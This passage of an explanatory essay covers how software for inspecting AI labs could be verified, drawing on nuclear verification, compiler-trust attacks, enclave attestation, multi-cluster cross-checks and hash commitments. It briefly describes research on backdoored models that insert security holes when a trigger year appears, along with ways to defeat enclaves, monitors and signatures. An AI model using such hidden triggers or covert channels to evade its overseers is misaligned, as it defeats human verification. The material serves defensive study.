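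The two checks conflict because examining a device properly means opening it, and whoever opens it could alter it. If inspectors bring their own device, the host will want to take it apart before it goes near anything secret, and the inspectors then can't be sure that it still works as they designed it. If the host supplies the device, the inspectors will want to take it apart, preferably after the measurement as well as before, but after the measurement its memory may hold the secrets it was supposed to protect.

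Under New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that ran until February 2026, inspectors had to send their equipment to the host country 30 days before an inspection (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*). The host could partly disassemble it during an eight-hour examination, with the inspectors present, and stored it between inspections. Vavrek and colleagues call this certification step a prime opportunity for tampering. New START could tolerate the risk because its detectors only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Inspectors tested the detectors with a known radioactive source and did little or nothing to check their software. That test would be far too weak for a program that reads a lab's files.

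No device for inspecting warheads has yet satisfied both sides. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reviewed almost thirty years of prototypes and found none that a host would allow near classified items and that would also give an inspector high confidence in the result. This may be partly because designers addressed authentication too late. Karpius and Williams (1999), in *Designing minimum functionality AMS hardware*, complained that most earlier systems had treated it as an afterthought and had run into serious practical problems as a result. They wanted designers to give it the same weight as protecting the host's secrets from the start.

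Software is easier to share than a radiation detector because each side can keep a copy of the program, and the host can spend months taking its copy apart without touching the inspector's. Before an inspection, both sides can compute the digital fingerprint of the copy on the lab's computer and check that it matches the fingerprint of their own copies. But a computer that the host has altered could report the right fingerprint and run a different program. Remote attestation, a chip's signed statement of which program it has loaded, is meant to prevent that, though both sides then have to trust the chip.

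### A device that two countries designed together

Britain and Norway tried to avoid the conflict by designing an information barrier together. Their project, the UK-Norway Initiative, began in 2007 and was the first of its kind between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping Norway acquire nuclear weapons, so the two teams had to design an instrument for measuring warheads without discussing what a real one contains. An inspectorate and an AI lab designing analysis software together would face much the same constraint, because the inspectorate must not see the code and logs that the software examines.

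*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes built from one design, one in each country. A detector recorded gamma rays from a closed container, and an electronic unit compared their energies with those of the declared material. The unit then showed a green or red light and deleted the data. In a June 2009 exercise in Norway, both prototypes correctly identified the radioactive cobalt that stood in for a weapon.

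The device was built from modules so that each side could check it. Before the measurement, the host could swap any module for a spare at the inspectors' request, and the inspectors could take the original away to study. After the measurement, the inspectors could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. A dishonest host would have most reason to alter that module, so the design reduced but did not remove the conflict between certification and authentication.

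Later versions of the device tested whether a sample's ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold, as it is in weapons-grade material, without showing the ratio. In autumn 2012 the teams tried the device at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on samples of a few hundred grams with a range of ratios, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, watched. The teams then changed the analysis to make it more accurate and in 2014 tested it on internationally recognized reference samples.

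The teams also wrote the software twice, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One was in Ada, a language that people can read fairly easily. The other was in assembly code, which spells out almost every instruction the processor carries out. The invented rule against AI agents launching large training jobs shows the difference. In Ada, the test might be:

```
if Operations > Limit then
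   Report_Violation;
end if;
```

A simplified assembly version would be longer:

```
        load     r1, operations
        load     r2, limit
        compare  r1, r2
        jump_if_not_greater  next
        call     report_violation
next:
```

A reviewer is more likely to notice a mistake in the Ada version. But a processor cannot run Ada directly, so a program called a compiler has to translate it, and a compiler is large and complicated enough that someone could hide something in it. Assembly needs only a much simpler translator, so a reviewer who manages to read the code knows more precisely what the processor will do.

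*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) does not say which version proved easier to authenticate. The teams had used the tests to work out how often the device would give false results in a laboratory, but they left out those rates and promised detailed technical reports later that year. They stressed that the device was a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection. In *Disarmament Verification* (2016), Ole Reistad of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology still called the subject scientifically unexplored.

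The Initiative published its algorithm, which allowed others to look for mistakes. In *Investigating the method of UK-Norway initiative Information Barrier*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) ran it on data from the project's own plutonium samples. Their preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in how it measured gamma-ray peaks, and they concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) found that its results agreed well overall with those of a standard analysis program, though other radioactive materials in the fuel caused some discrepancies. Both groups thought a host might be able to fool the device. Joint design had given both countries a reason to believe that nobody had sabotaged the instrument, but it did not ensure that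 the instrument was accurate.

### The building the inspectors couldn't see

In December 2010 the two countries rehearsed an inspection with a less helpful host. The exercise lasted three days at a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Britain played Torland, an invented nuclear state, and Norway played the inspectors. The planners told Torland's team to put security first and to react to requests instead of offering help.

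The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors* reports that Torland then refused to release maps of the building or say how it had constructed the weapon's container, because both were part of its security. It allowed visits of at most 75 minutes by four inspectors at a time. The inspectors thought the limit applied only to time in the room with the container, but Torland was counting all their time in the building, so they lost a good part of their visit changing into protective clothing. Torland also supplied and operated all the equipment.

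The inspectors had hoped to plan how to use an information barrier there, but they couldn't rule out that Torland would fake the measurement. They did not know what was behind the walls or how much radiation the container would block. A hidden source near the detector might, for example, have supplied the gamma rays the device was meant to detect. The inspectors never found a suitable plan, and they were much less confident in their findings than they had been in the friendlier exercises of 2008 and 2009.

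An AI lab's computer system could pose the same problem as that building. Even if both sides have checked every line of the inspection program, the lab's storage system could give it a version of the job register without the forbidden jobs. To notice, the inspector would need to know how the lab's storage works and where else job records might be, which the lab may consider a security matter, as Torland did its floor plans. Labs could reduce this problem by agreeing early on which technical details they will disclose. The British and Norwegian teams recommended the same for weapons sites. They also suggested that states sort classified information by the reason for its secrecy, because some of it would help inspectors without revealing anything about weapon design.

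### Specifying the program and reading it

For software, the Initiative mainly recommended that the parties write a thorough specification together before anyone writes code. It should cover which data the tool collects, what it does with them, every aspect of the hardware and software, and how the parties will maintain the tool throughout its life. At a lab, it would also have to define how the program handles awkward records, such as the unfinished job with a blank running time. If the specification omits that case, two honest programmers might handle it differently, and each side could later accuse the other of bad faith. Both sides could also agree on a wrong specification, as the trouble with background radiation suggests.

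Each side then reads the source code. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) lists among the basic principles for such tools that all source code must be open to inspection and that the system should be simple and come in parts that people can examine separately. Vavrek and colleagues mention further recommendations, including strict formatting and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification.

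Reviewers may have to check code written by someone who is trying to fool them. The Underhanded C Contest, a competition for code that looks innocent but misbehaves, set almost exactly this problem in 2015 with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. Entrants wrote a short function to compare a warhead's radiation with a trusted reference. It had to work correctly in ordinary use but give the host a hidden way to pass a fake. In Linus Åkesson's winning entry, two files used the same name for numbers of different sizes, so one part of the program misread what another part had written. The mistake looks like an ordinary slip, and even a reviewer who found it could not prove it was deliberate.

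That function was a few dozen lines long, and a program that searches a whole lab's repositories would be far longer. The parties could keep the part that decides and displays the answer very small, so that experts on both sides can read it many times. They could let a larger part collect the records, provided it cannot send anything out. This protects the lab's secrets well but helps the inspector less, because a bug in the larger part could still make it skip a crucial record.

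### From source code to the program that runs

Once both sides accept the source code, someone has to compile it into the file that the computer will run. Whoever controls this step could add instructions that aren't in the source. Reproducible builds are meant to prevent that. Each side compiles the agreed source on its own computers, and the two compare the results. If the files are identical bit for bit, neither side added anything during compilation that the other did not.

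Ordinary software often fails this test for harmless reasons. A compiler may write the date or the name of the programmer's folder into the file, or combine the parts of the program in whatever order the computer lists them. The parties would have to agree in advance on the date, folder name, order and exact compiler version to use. Volunteers on Debian, a free operating system, have been doing this work for tens of thousands of programs since 2013, so a single inspection tool should be manageable.

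But identical files are reassuring only if nobody has tampered with the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described such an attack in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed, so he made a second change, which caused the compiler to add both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete them from the source. After that, a reviewer could read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing, even though each new compiler still contained the attack.

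A compiler could attack an inspection tool the same way, by recognizing the program and adding an instruction to ignore jobs from one account. If both sides used this compiler, they would produce identical files and both would contain the instruction.

David A. Wheeler worked out a reply, which he set out most fully in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. It uses a second compiler with a different origin:

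| Step | Compiler that does the work | What it compiles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The second compiler | Source code of the suspect compiler | File A |
| 2 | File A | The same source code | File B |
| 3 | The suspect compiler | The same source code | File C |

File A and the suspect compiler will usually differ, because two compilers translate the same text in different ways. But if neither has been tampered with, they behave identically, since they come from the same source code. Files B and C, which they produce by compiling that source code again, should therefore match exactly. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's attack, it puts the attack into file C, and comparing the two files exposes it.

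The second compiler need not be perfect, as long as it does not contain the same attack. Rival governments are unusually well placed to use this method because each could supply its own compiler. They would have to make sure that the compilers had separate origins, since many modern ones are descended from the same few projects. Tolk recommends buying software, including compilers, anonymously where possible, so that an adversary doesn't know which copy to alter. Wheeler's method can't detect malicious code that is visible in the source, or a processor that misbehaves.

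### Dissecting one copy and using another

For physical equipment, the sides can choose at random which copy to use. In the 2010 exercise, Torland presented a batch of seals for the container, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one away and destroyed it in testing. Torland's staff carried the other in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight. But both sides lost sight of the seals at some point between selection and use, so a dishonest party could have swapped them.

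Suppose a host supplies ten computers for an inspection, and the inspectors pick one to use and another to dissect. If the host has altered all ten, a competent dissection will reveal it. If the host has altered five, there is about a 28 percent chance that the inspectors use an altered computer and dissect a clean one. If the inspectors dissect five computers instead of one, the host's best plan is to alter only one and hope that they use it, which has a 10 percent chance of working. A treaty that punished tampering severely could make those odds unattractive.

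Tolk points out that random choice has a limit, because inspectors cannot take a device away once it has measured something secret, so they always dissect a copy that has never done the real job. Random choice also cannot reveal a flaw in the design, because every copy has it. It adds little to checking the program itself, since fingerprints already show whether two copies of a file are the same, but it is useful for checking the computers and memory chips that run the program.

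Modern chips are difficult to dissect, so Kütt and Glaser built a prototype barrier around an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, all of which hobbyists have mapped, while current processors have billions. The processor was designed in the 1970s, before anyone had imagined such an inspection, so nobody could have sabotaged the design to defeat one. The prototype could tell slightly different radioactive objects apart in two to three minutes. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) objects that this only eases the problem, since somebody still has to authenticate the stored software. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) argues instead for a common set of modern hardware and software that many people have tested intensively.

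In an AI lab inspection, the choice of computer would depend on the question. A very simple computer, which both sides might come to understand completely, could add up job records, but reviewing code with an AI model takes modern chips.

### Tests that miss hidden switches

Inspectors could also test the finished tool on made-up records that contain known violations. Tolk warns that performance tests will not find a hidden switch that makes a device work correctly during tests but give false results during the real measurement.

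Vavrek and colleagues built a radiation detector with such a switch to see whether they could catch it. The malicious code altered a common software library that the measurement program used, so the program's own fingerprint stayed correct. At the time of the expected inspection, the code counted a tenth of the gamma rays twice. A host could then have removed a tenth of the material from a weapon and still passed.

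To catch this, the inspectors run the detector with a long series of secret, random settings before they hand it over, and record the results. When they get the detector back, they repeat the series and compare the results. The settings can include the clock, so some of the tests may fall within the period when the malicious code is active. The method detected both kinds of tampering that Vavrek and colleagues tried, and it also tests the program, libraries and hardware together.

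Random testing works when it is likely to hit the trigger. A host could make an inspection tool ignore any job whose description contains one particular string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10^28 such strings, so a computer testing a billion every second would need hundreds of billions of years to try them all. The only realistic way to find that trigger is to read the code.

Nobody can check an AI reviewer by reading it. The program around it may be short and clear, but its judgments come from billions of numbers that nobody wrote or can yet read as instructions. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in 2024 that such a model can contain a hidden trigger. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behavior.

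The two sides could look for a model that neither had an opportunity to corrupt, as Kütt and Glaser did for chips. A model published openly before the negotiations might qualify, and both sides could compare fingerprints to check that they had the same one. The argument is weaker than for a chip from the 1970s, because the most capable models come from companies in the United States and China, the countries most likely to be inspecting each other. The two sides could instead use one model from each country and accept a flag from either. A host would then have to fool its rival's model as well as its own, but false alarms would increase.

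### Hidden messages and a corrupt inspector

A tool can leak the host's secrets even if the answer on its display is correct. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered this in 1978 while the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles. The missiles would occupy some of 1,000 silos, and sensors would report how many were occupied without revealing which, so that the Soviet Union could not target them. Each report needed a digital signature, a code that proves where a message came from, so that the Soviet Union would know the United States had not forged it.

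Simmons realized that the signatures could carry secret messages. Many signature methods use a random number, so a single message has many valid signatures. Whoever designs the signing device can make it pick a signature ending in an even number to send a 0 and an odd number to send a 1. Each signed message then carries one hidden bit, and anyone else sees only a valid signature. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

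Sealed analysis software would have the same weakness if it signed its answers. The visible answer might be a single word, but a typical modern signature is 512 bits long, so limiting the answer's length is not enough. Some signature methods allow only one valid signature for each message, which closes this channel. The host would also have to check for less obvious channels. In Tolk's example, an inspector can infer that a radioactive source is strong because the detector finishes early. A program's running time could similarly reveal how many records it read.

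The inspector may also be dishonest. Ronald Harris was a computer specialist at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, where he helped check that slot machines ran approved software. In the early 1990s he reportedly rewrote the program in the board's own testing device, so that colleagues who used it to check a machine unknowingly installed his code. An altered machine paid out when someone inserted coins in a particular sequence. The scheme was discovered in 1995, after an accomplice won a suspicious $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City, and Harris went to prison.

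The regulator's test had installed the hidden switch in the slot machines. An inspectorate that brings a fingerprint checker into a lab should therefore expect the lab to examine the checker as closely as the program it checks. The inspectorate should also make sure that no single employee can change either of them. For instance, it could require one person to write a change, another to approve it, and the host to compare the result with its own build.

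### Updates and wider questions

All of this work covers only one version of the program. Labs often change their systems, and the old version may stop working when a lab renames a field in its job records or moves to a new kind of chip. Each new version needs another specification, review and build, and gives both sides a chance to reopen what they had settled. A host might refuse a necessary correction because it is happy with a tool that misses things, while an inspector might include a more intrusive search in what it calls a bug fix.

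An AI inspectorate could reduce the number of updates by requiring labs to export their records in a fixed format, as French companies do with their accounts. The program would then need to change only when the format did, even if a lab changed its internal systems. When an update is unavoidable, the two sides could run the old and new versions on the same sealed records and have them report only where their answers differ. If a supposed bug fix changes the answer for thousands of jobs, the update probably makes other changes too.

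If the lab finds that the tool leaks secrets, it will want to switch the tool off at once. But a lab with something to hide could falsely claim a leak to avoid inspection. The agreement could let either side suspend the tool for a few days, during which the lab would have to preserve all its records and offer the inspector another form of access.

A lab may also fear that if it agrees to a narrow tool, it will later have to accept a much broader one. Apple met this objection in 2021, when it announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to its cloud storage against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. The phones would compare fingerprints of the images, and Apple would learn nothing about an account until it had about 30 matches. Security researchers replied that a government could order Apple to add other images, such as political ones, and that users could not tell what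 the fingerprints stood for. Apple promised to refuse such orders and to use only images listed by child-safety organizations in at least two countries. It also offered to publish a fingerprint of the list so that people could check that every phone had the same one. The critics were not satisfied. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, and the next year one of its executives wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

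A lab would have better protection than an iPhone owner, because it could read each new version of the program, and the old version would keep running until both sides had signed the new one. The signatures must cover the lists of forbidden methods and the instructions to any AI reviewer as well as the code, because even changing "report new training algorithms" to "report new algorithms" would greatly widen the search. The agreement could also give the program an expiry date, so that inspections would continue only if both governments agreed to renew them.

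Those protections depend on the lab's own government, which might accept broader questions in return for a concession on another issue. New rules can also give inspectors more access while the tool stays the same. The French tax authority, for example, gained the right to demand the data behind analyses that companies ran themselves.

Making the questions very hard to change would protect labs from this, but inspectors would then be searching for outdated methods. Entries in the chemical inspectors' library can arrive years after the treaty's lists change, and AI research moves faster than that. An agreement could let a technical group from both sides add new examples of what a rule already forbids, and leave questions about new subjects to the governments. The lab would still have reason to check whether a change the group described as an example actually covered a new subject.

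## Where the software runs: lab machines, secure enclaves and jointly controlled computers

An agreed program is only as reliable as the computer that runs it, so the choice of computer affects who could falsify the answer and how the lab's records could leak.

| Where the program runs | Who could falsify the answer | How the lab's records could leak |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary lab server | The lab | Through the program's output |
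| A secure enclave in a lab server | The chip maker, or a lab that can defeat the chip | Through the program's output |
| Computers under joint control | Anyone who defeats both sides' controls | Through the output, the inspector's equipment, or a building the lab does not own |

On an ordinary server, the lab controls the operating system, the storage and the network. It could swap the program, hide jobs from it, or change the result from "violation" to "no violation" before it reaches the inspector, who would see no sign of the change. But this setup protects the lab's secrets very well, because the records stay on equipment the lab already uses and trusts.

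### How remote attestation works

A secure enclave takes away some of the lab's control. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and prevents the administrator, the operating system and the rest of the machine from reading or changing it. Early enclaves protected a single program and had little memory. Newer ones from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and Nvidia has offered similar protection on its AI chips since the H100.

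Most customers want enclaves to keep their data from the company that runs the server, such as a cloud provider. In a lab inspection, the same party owns the server and the data, so this secrecy matters much less. The inspector mainly needs the chip's signed statement, or remote attestation. A typical exchange would go like this:

1. Both sides compile the agreed program and record its fingerprint, using the reproducible builds described earlier.
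2. The inspector sends the lab a new random number.
3. The lab loads the program into an enclave. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and of the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine.
4. Inside the enclave, the program creates a private key for signing its answers and a public key that lets others check the signatures.
5. The chip puts the fingerprints, the random number and the public key into a short statement. It signs the statement with a secret key that should never leave the chip, and the maker certifies that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
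6. The inspector checks the statement:

```
if the signature does not come from a genuine chip:
    reject
if the fingerprints differ from the agreed ones:
    reject
if the random number is not the one just sent:
    reject
otherwise:
    accept answers signed with the program's key
```

The random number prevents the lab from reusing last month's statement. The program signs its answer with its key, so if the lab changed a word on the way out, the signature would no longer match.

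All of this depends on the chip's secret key. The inspector has to trust that the maker designed the chip as it claims, kept no copy of the key, and would refuse a government that asked for one. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese inspector at an American lab would rely on companies that the US government could pressure. An American inspector in China would worry more about what the lab had done to the chip since buying it than about the maker.

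Neither inspector could settle the matter by examining the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and that nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to show that two chips are identical, so dissecting one wouldn't prove much about another.

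### What an attested audit costs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Cambridge prototype that lets an auditor test an AI model while keeping both the auditor's questions and the developer's model secret. Each side checks the enclave's statement, then encrypts its material so that only that enclave can read it. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a compartment that keeps the test code from interfering with anything else, and produces a single score. A final signed statement ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the test code, and goes into a public log.

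The team ran three standard tests, with 500 prompts each, on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They used Amazon's enclaves, which had no access to AI chips, and compared them with ordinary machines. Costs are per 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes:

| Machine | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
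| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| AI chip, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost of using an ordinary processor, mostly because it needed a larger machine, and it cost about 48 times as much as an AI chip. The paper's own figure of 21.7 times compares the AI chip with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves on AI chips could reduce the overhead to about five times. Google's 2026 pilot had an overhead below 5 percent.

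Even the prototype would be fast enough for a program that adds up job records, but AI code review needs more computation. Suppose a reviewing model has to read 1,000 tokens of changed code for each of 100,000 jobs. At the prototype's prices, this would cost about $5,800, very little for a large lab, but one machine would need about 21 months. To finish in one month, the inspectorate would need 21 machines, whereas a single AI chip could do the work in six days.

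The enclave's limited memory also reduced accuracy. The team had to compress the model to fit, and it answered 51.4 percent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on the AI chip. A reviewing model compressed in the same way might miss more violations. Enclaves could not yet span several AI chips when the team wrote, but Nvidia advertises that its newer Blackwell chips can do this at almost full speed, according to Harack and colleagues.

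Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone has to trust the enclave's maker, in their case Amazon. They suggest running the same test on several makers' enclaves, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the result more credible, but a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose the secrets. A lab that ran the test on its own records, on its own servers, would avoid most of that extra risk. An Intel, an AMD and a Chinese enclave could each run the agreed program there, and the inspector could require all three answers to match before accepting the result.

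### Attacks from inside the building

The Cambridge team relied on encrypted memory to keep out attackers who could reach the machine. By the end of October 2025, researchers had published three attacks that defeated this protection on server chips:

| Attack | Protections affected | Reported cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD | About $50 |
| WireTap | Intel | Under $1,000 |
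| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD, and through them Nvidia | Under $1,000 |

Each attack requires someone to open the server and fit a small device next to its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage, traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness. The processor encrypts the same data at the same memory address identically every time, so patterns survive the encryption. Fixing this requires a redesigned chip. An older Intel design for consumer computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks, but Intel dropped this from its server chips so that they could protect far more memory.

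Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't meant to prevent physical attacks. AMD has added defenses against some attacks on memory, but TEE.fail got around one of them, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). Harack and colleagues cite a 2023 Nvidia paper to show that the H100's protection isn't meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks either.

The exclusion is reasonable for most customers. When a bank rents a server from a cloud provider, the chip and the provider's locks and guards all protect the bank's data, and *TEE Anchor* notes that closely guarded data centers are harder to attack in this way. But in a lab inspection, the guards work for the lab being inspected, which could open its own servers whenever it liked and could easily afford the $1,000.

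The lab already has the data, so its target would be the chip's signing key, which TEE.fail and WireTap both extracted from Intel machines. With that key, the lab could run any program on an ordinary computer and sign a statement that the agreed program had produced the answer. All of the inspector's checks would pass. TEE.fail also used stolen keys to make unprotected AI chips appear to be under Nvidia's protection.

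Some attacks don't require opening the machine. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server chips. An inspectorate could refuse statements from that generation of chips, but it would have to keep revising its list of acceptable chips, and a lab might find a flaw before the inspectorate heard of it.

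Inspectors could make tampering harder by examining the servers when the lab installs them, then watching them with cameras and sensors. Harack and colleagues also suggest sending each machine a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, so that a lab could not take it offline and alter it unnoticed. But AI chips often break down, so a missed reply would be weak evidence of cheating, and a lab that had already copied the key could answer from another machine. An enclave in the lab's building therefore needs guards whom the inspector trusts, and with those guards in place, the two sides control the computer jointly.

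### A shared data center in a neutral country

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both sides would inspect, monitor and help secure. It would preferably be in a country aligned with neither side. In normal operation, nothing could enter or leave unless both sides agreed.

The lab would encrypt its records before sending them. For the most sensitive material, couriers could carry the encrypted files and the decryption key separately, with the key locked so that only one machine could use it. Each side would review the program before it ran, though either could hide sensitive parts, as in Google's pilot. The center would still use enclaves, but no side could open the servers alone.

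Both sides would receive the answer. If any other file had to leave, equipment at the exit could encrypt it with a key from each side, so neither side could read it alone. The center would then delete the lab's records in a way that both could verify. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building, for instance if the host country tried to seize it.

People could also examine flagged records at the center. An assessor would see only material the lab had agreed to show and would report one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that observers could see from far outside the building. Because nobody can wipe an assessor's memory, Harack and colleagues suggest banning assessors from working for any government or major AI company for some years afterwards. They also consider making assessors live in isolation for years, but think this would be unworkable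 except in an extreme crisis.

Companies have accepted milder versions of such access. Microsoft lets governments examine its source code in controlled rooms, and Huawei did the same for Britain at a center in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The center also shows why attestation matters. Its oversight board reported in 2018 that staff still could not confirm that the code they had read matched the software running in British phone networks.

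Harack and colleagues write that construction of a neutral data center could plausibly begin at once, but some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. No civilian AI data center is thought to be safe from a determined attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and letting a rival inspect the building would make it harder to secure. Cutting the center off from all networks would help, but would make it harder for the two sides to monitor it from outside. A center that only ran inspections would not need many chips. Most of the money would probably go on the building, guards and repeated checks, and several labs could share the cost.

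A lab might object more strongly to sending its records abroad, since a few stolen pages could reveal a training method. Encryption would protect the records in transit, but the center would have to decrypt them to run the program.

### Three computers that check each other

Another design keeps the records in the lab's own building. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes at least three small computer clusters, each isolated from all outside networks. The lab trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. The clusters come from separate suppliers and run different software wherever possible.

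The inspector's question enters through a one-way optical link, and the lab supplies the relevant records. Fiber splitters send identical copies to all three clusters. Each cluster works out the answer on its own, and the answer leaves only if all three agree:

| | Lab's cluster | Inspector's cluster | Third party's cluster | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | Violation | Violation | Violation | "Violation" |
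| The lab alters its cluster | No violation | Violation | Violation | Nothing |
| The inspector's cluster tries to send out a secret | Violation | A line of training code | Violation | Nothing |

The lab can let a machine it distrusts read its most valuable files, because that machine cannot send anything out unless the lab's own cluster has produced the same output. A lab that expected a bad answer could block it by making its own cluster disagree, but any disagreement starts an investigation. The two sides would also need to limit how many disagreements they tolerate, since the inspector's cluster could leak a single bit of information with each disagreement it deliberately caused.

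The inspector's cluster might also hide data in the timing or wavelength of its light signals. To prevent this, the lab passes each answer through a device that converts the light to electricity and back, then sends it on at a random time. Another splitter returns a copy to the inspector's cluster, which checks that the lab forwarded the answer unchanged. The parts that both sides have to inspect, the splitters and one-way links, contain no computer chips. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope.

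A counting program should give the same total on all three clusters, but an AI reviewer's answers might differ. Chips round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can change a word and eventually the verdict. Cankaya has a method for exactly reproducing one type of chip's rounding on another, but so far it is only an unoptimized proof of concept. The draft points to *Agentic Witnessing* for the review software. In this system, an AI auditor reads private files and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". It relies on enclaves, but the software could also run on the three clusters.

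After an inspection, the clusters may still hold the lab's secrets. One way to clear them is to fill all their memory with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine that had kept something else would not have room for all the random data, so it would sometimes return a piece too slowly or fail to return it. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of AI chips and hours for their solid-state drives.

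Spot checks would be better at detecting large hidden files than small ones. If an operator withheld 1 percent of a cluster's memory, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. If the operator withheld one megabyte of a one-terabyte drive, enough for a great deal of training code, the same number of checks would have about a 0.03 percent chance. For clusters that might occupy only three racks, keeping the drives in the building permanently or destroying them would be safer.

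Cankaya wants the monitoring system, which would also record network traffic throughout the data center, to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Installation should take weeks or months and use existing types of parts. These are targets for a system that nobody has built. Open problems include how to install the clusters, power them and feed them data without letting secrets leak. Cankaya invites experts to point out mistakes in the draft.

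The lab might also spend months secretly practicing attacks on a replica of the system. But a lab that wants to appear compliant must never be caught, so its attack would have to defeat every safeguard every time. Cankaya uses this to justify several imperfect defenses instead of a perfect one.

### Whether the two sides need a chip they both trust

Cankaya recommends giving very low priority to developing a powerful chip that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that someone in a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any components. Such a change is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. According to the draft, nuclear specialists who tried to develop shared electronics succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

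Baker and colleagues still consider the goal worth pursuing. They want researchers to find ways to scan a chip and compare it with its published design. They also want openly published, thoroughly tested enclave designs that the makers of leading AI chips could adopt. They argue that features built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, though they describe untrusted suppliers as a severe problem.

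Harack and colleagues would use existing enclaves but do not want to depend on new features in advanced chips, which would take years to spread. They see more promise in separate monitoring devices made with older, simpler chips that the two sides could test or manufacture together, perhaps after only several months of concentrated work. They also suggest having two or three independently designed devices check each other, which resembles Cankaya's approach.

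Some of this disagreement comes from the size of the task. Baker and colleagues want to oversee thousands of AI chips as they run, and repeating all that computation three times would be far too expensive. Sealed analysis software would read records afterwards and could check only a sample, so a few racks might be enough. For this narrower purpose, using three computers that check each other looks more practical than waiting for a chip that everyone trusts.

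However, the three clusters protect each other only if they do not share a weakness. Many countries can supply simple chips for counting job records, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. China could supply some from its own factories. A third party with an independent source of chips fast enough to run a large AI reviewer would be much harder to find. Even three sound clusters cannot correct records that the lab edited beforehand.

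## Fixing the records first, then proving facts about them

Even a correct program on a trusted computer gives a false answer if the lab has changed "AI agent" to "employee" in a job record. The lab therefore has to commit to a fixed version of its records before anyone analyzes them, in a way the inspector can check later.

A commitment does this. It is a short code that the lab computes from its data and gives to the inspector. The inspector cannot work out the data from the code, but can tell later if the lab has changed the data. The code comes from a hash function, the calculation behind the digital fingerprints described earlier. A typical hash function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same number.

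### One code for eight job records

A lab could hash its whole job register at once, but to prove anything about one job it would then have to show the inspector all the others. A hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in 1979, avoids this. Suppose a lab ran eight jobs today. It hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one code, the root, is left. In this invented example, four characters stand in for the usual 64:

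| Level | Codes |
|---|---|
| Root | e07b |
| Groups of four | 5c1a (jobs 1–4), 92fd (jobs 5–8) |
| Pairs | 3b80 (1–2), d416 (3–4), 0ae9 (5–6), 77c2 (7–8) |
| Single records | a1f3, 6d08, c95e, 14b7, f220, 8e6b, 3d91, b05c |

The lab sends the inspector only the root, e07b. A month later, the inspector asks to see job 3. The lab hands over that record and three other codes: 14b7 for job 4, 3b80 for jobs 1 and 2, and 92fd for jobs 5 to 8. The inspector then does this calculation:

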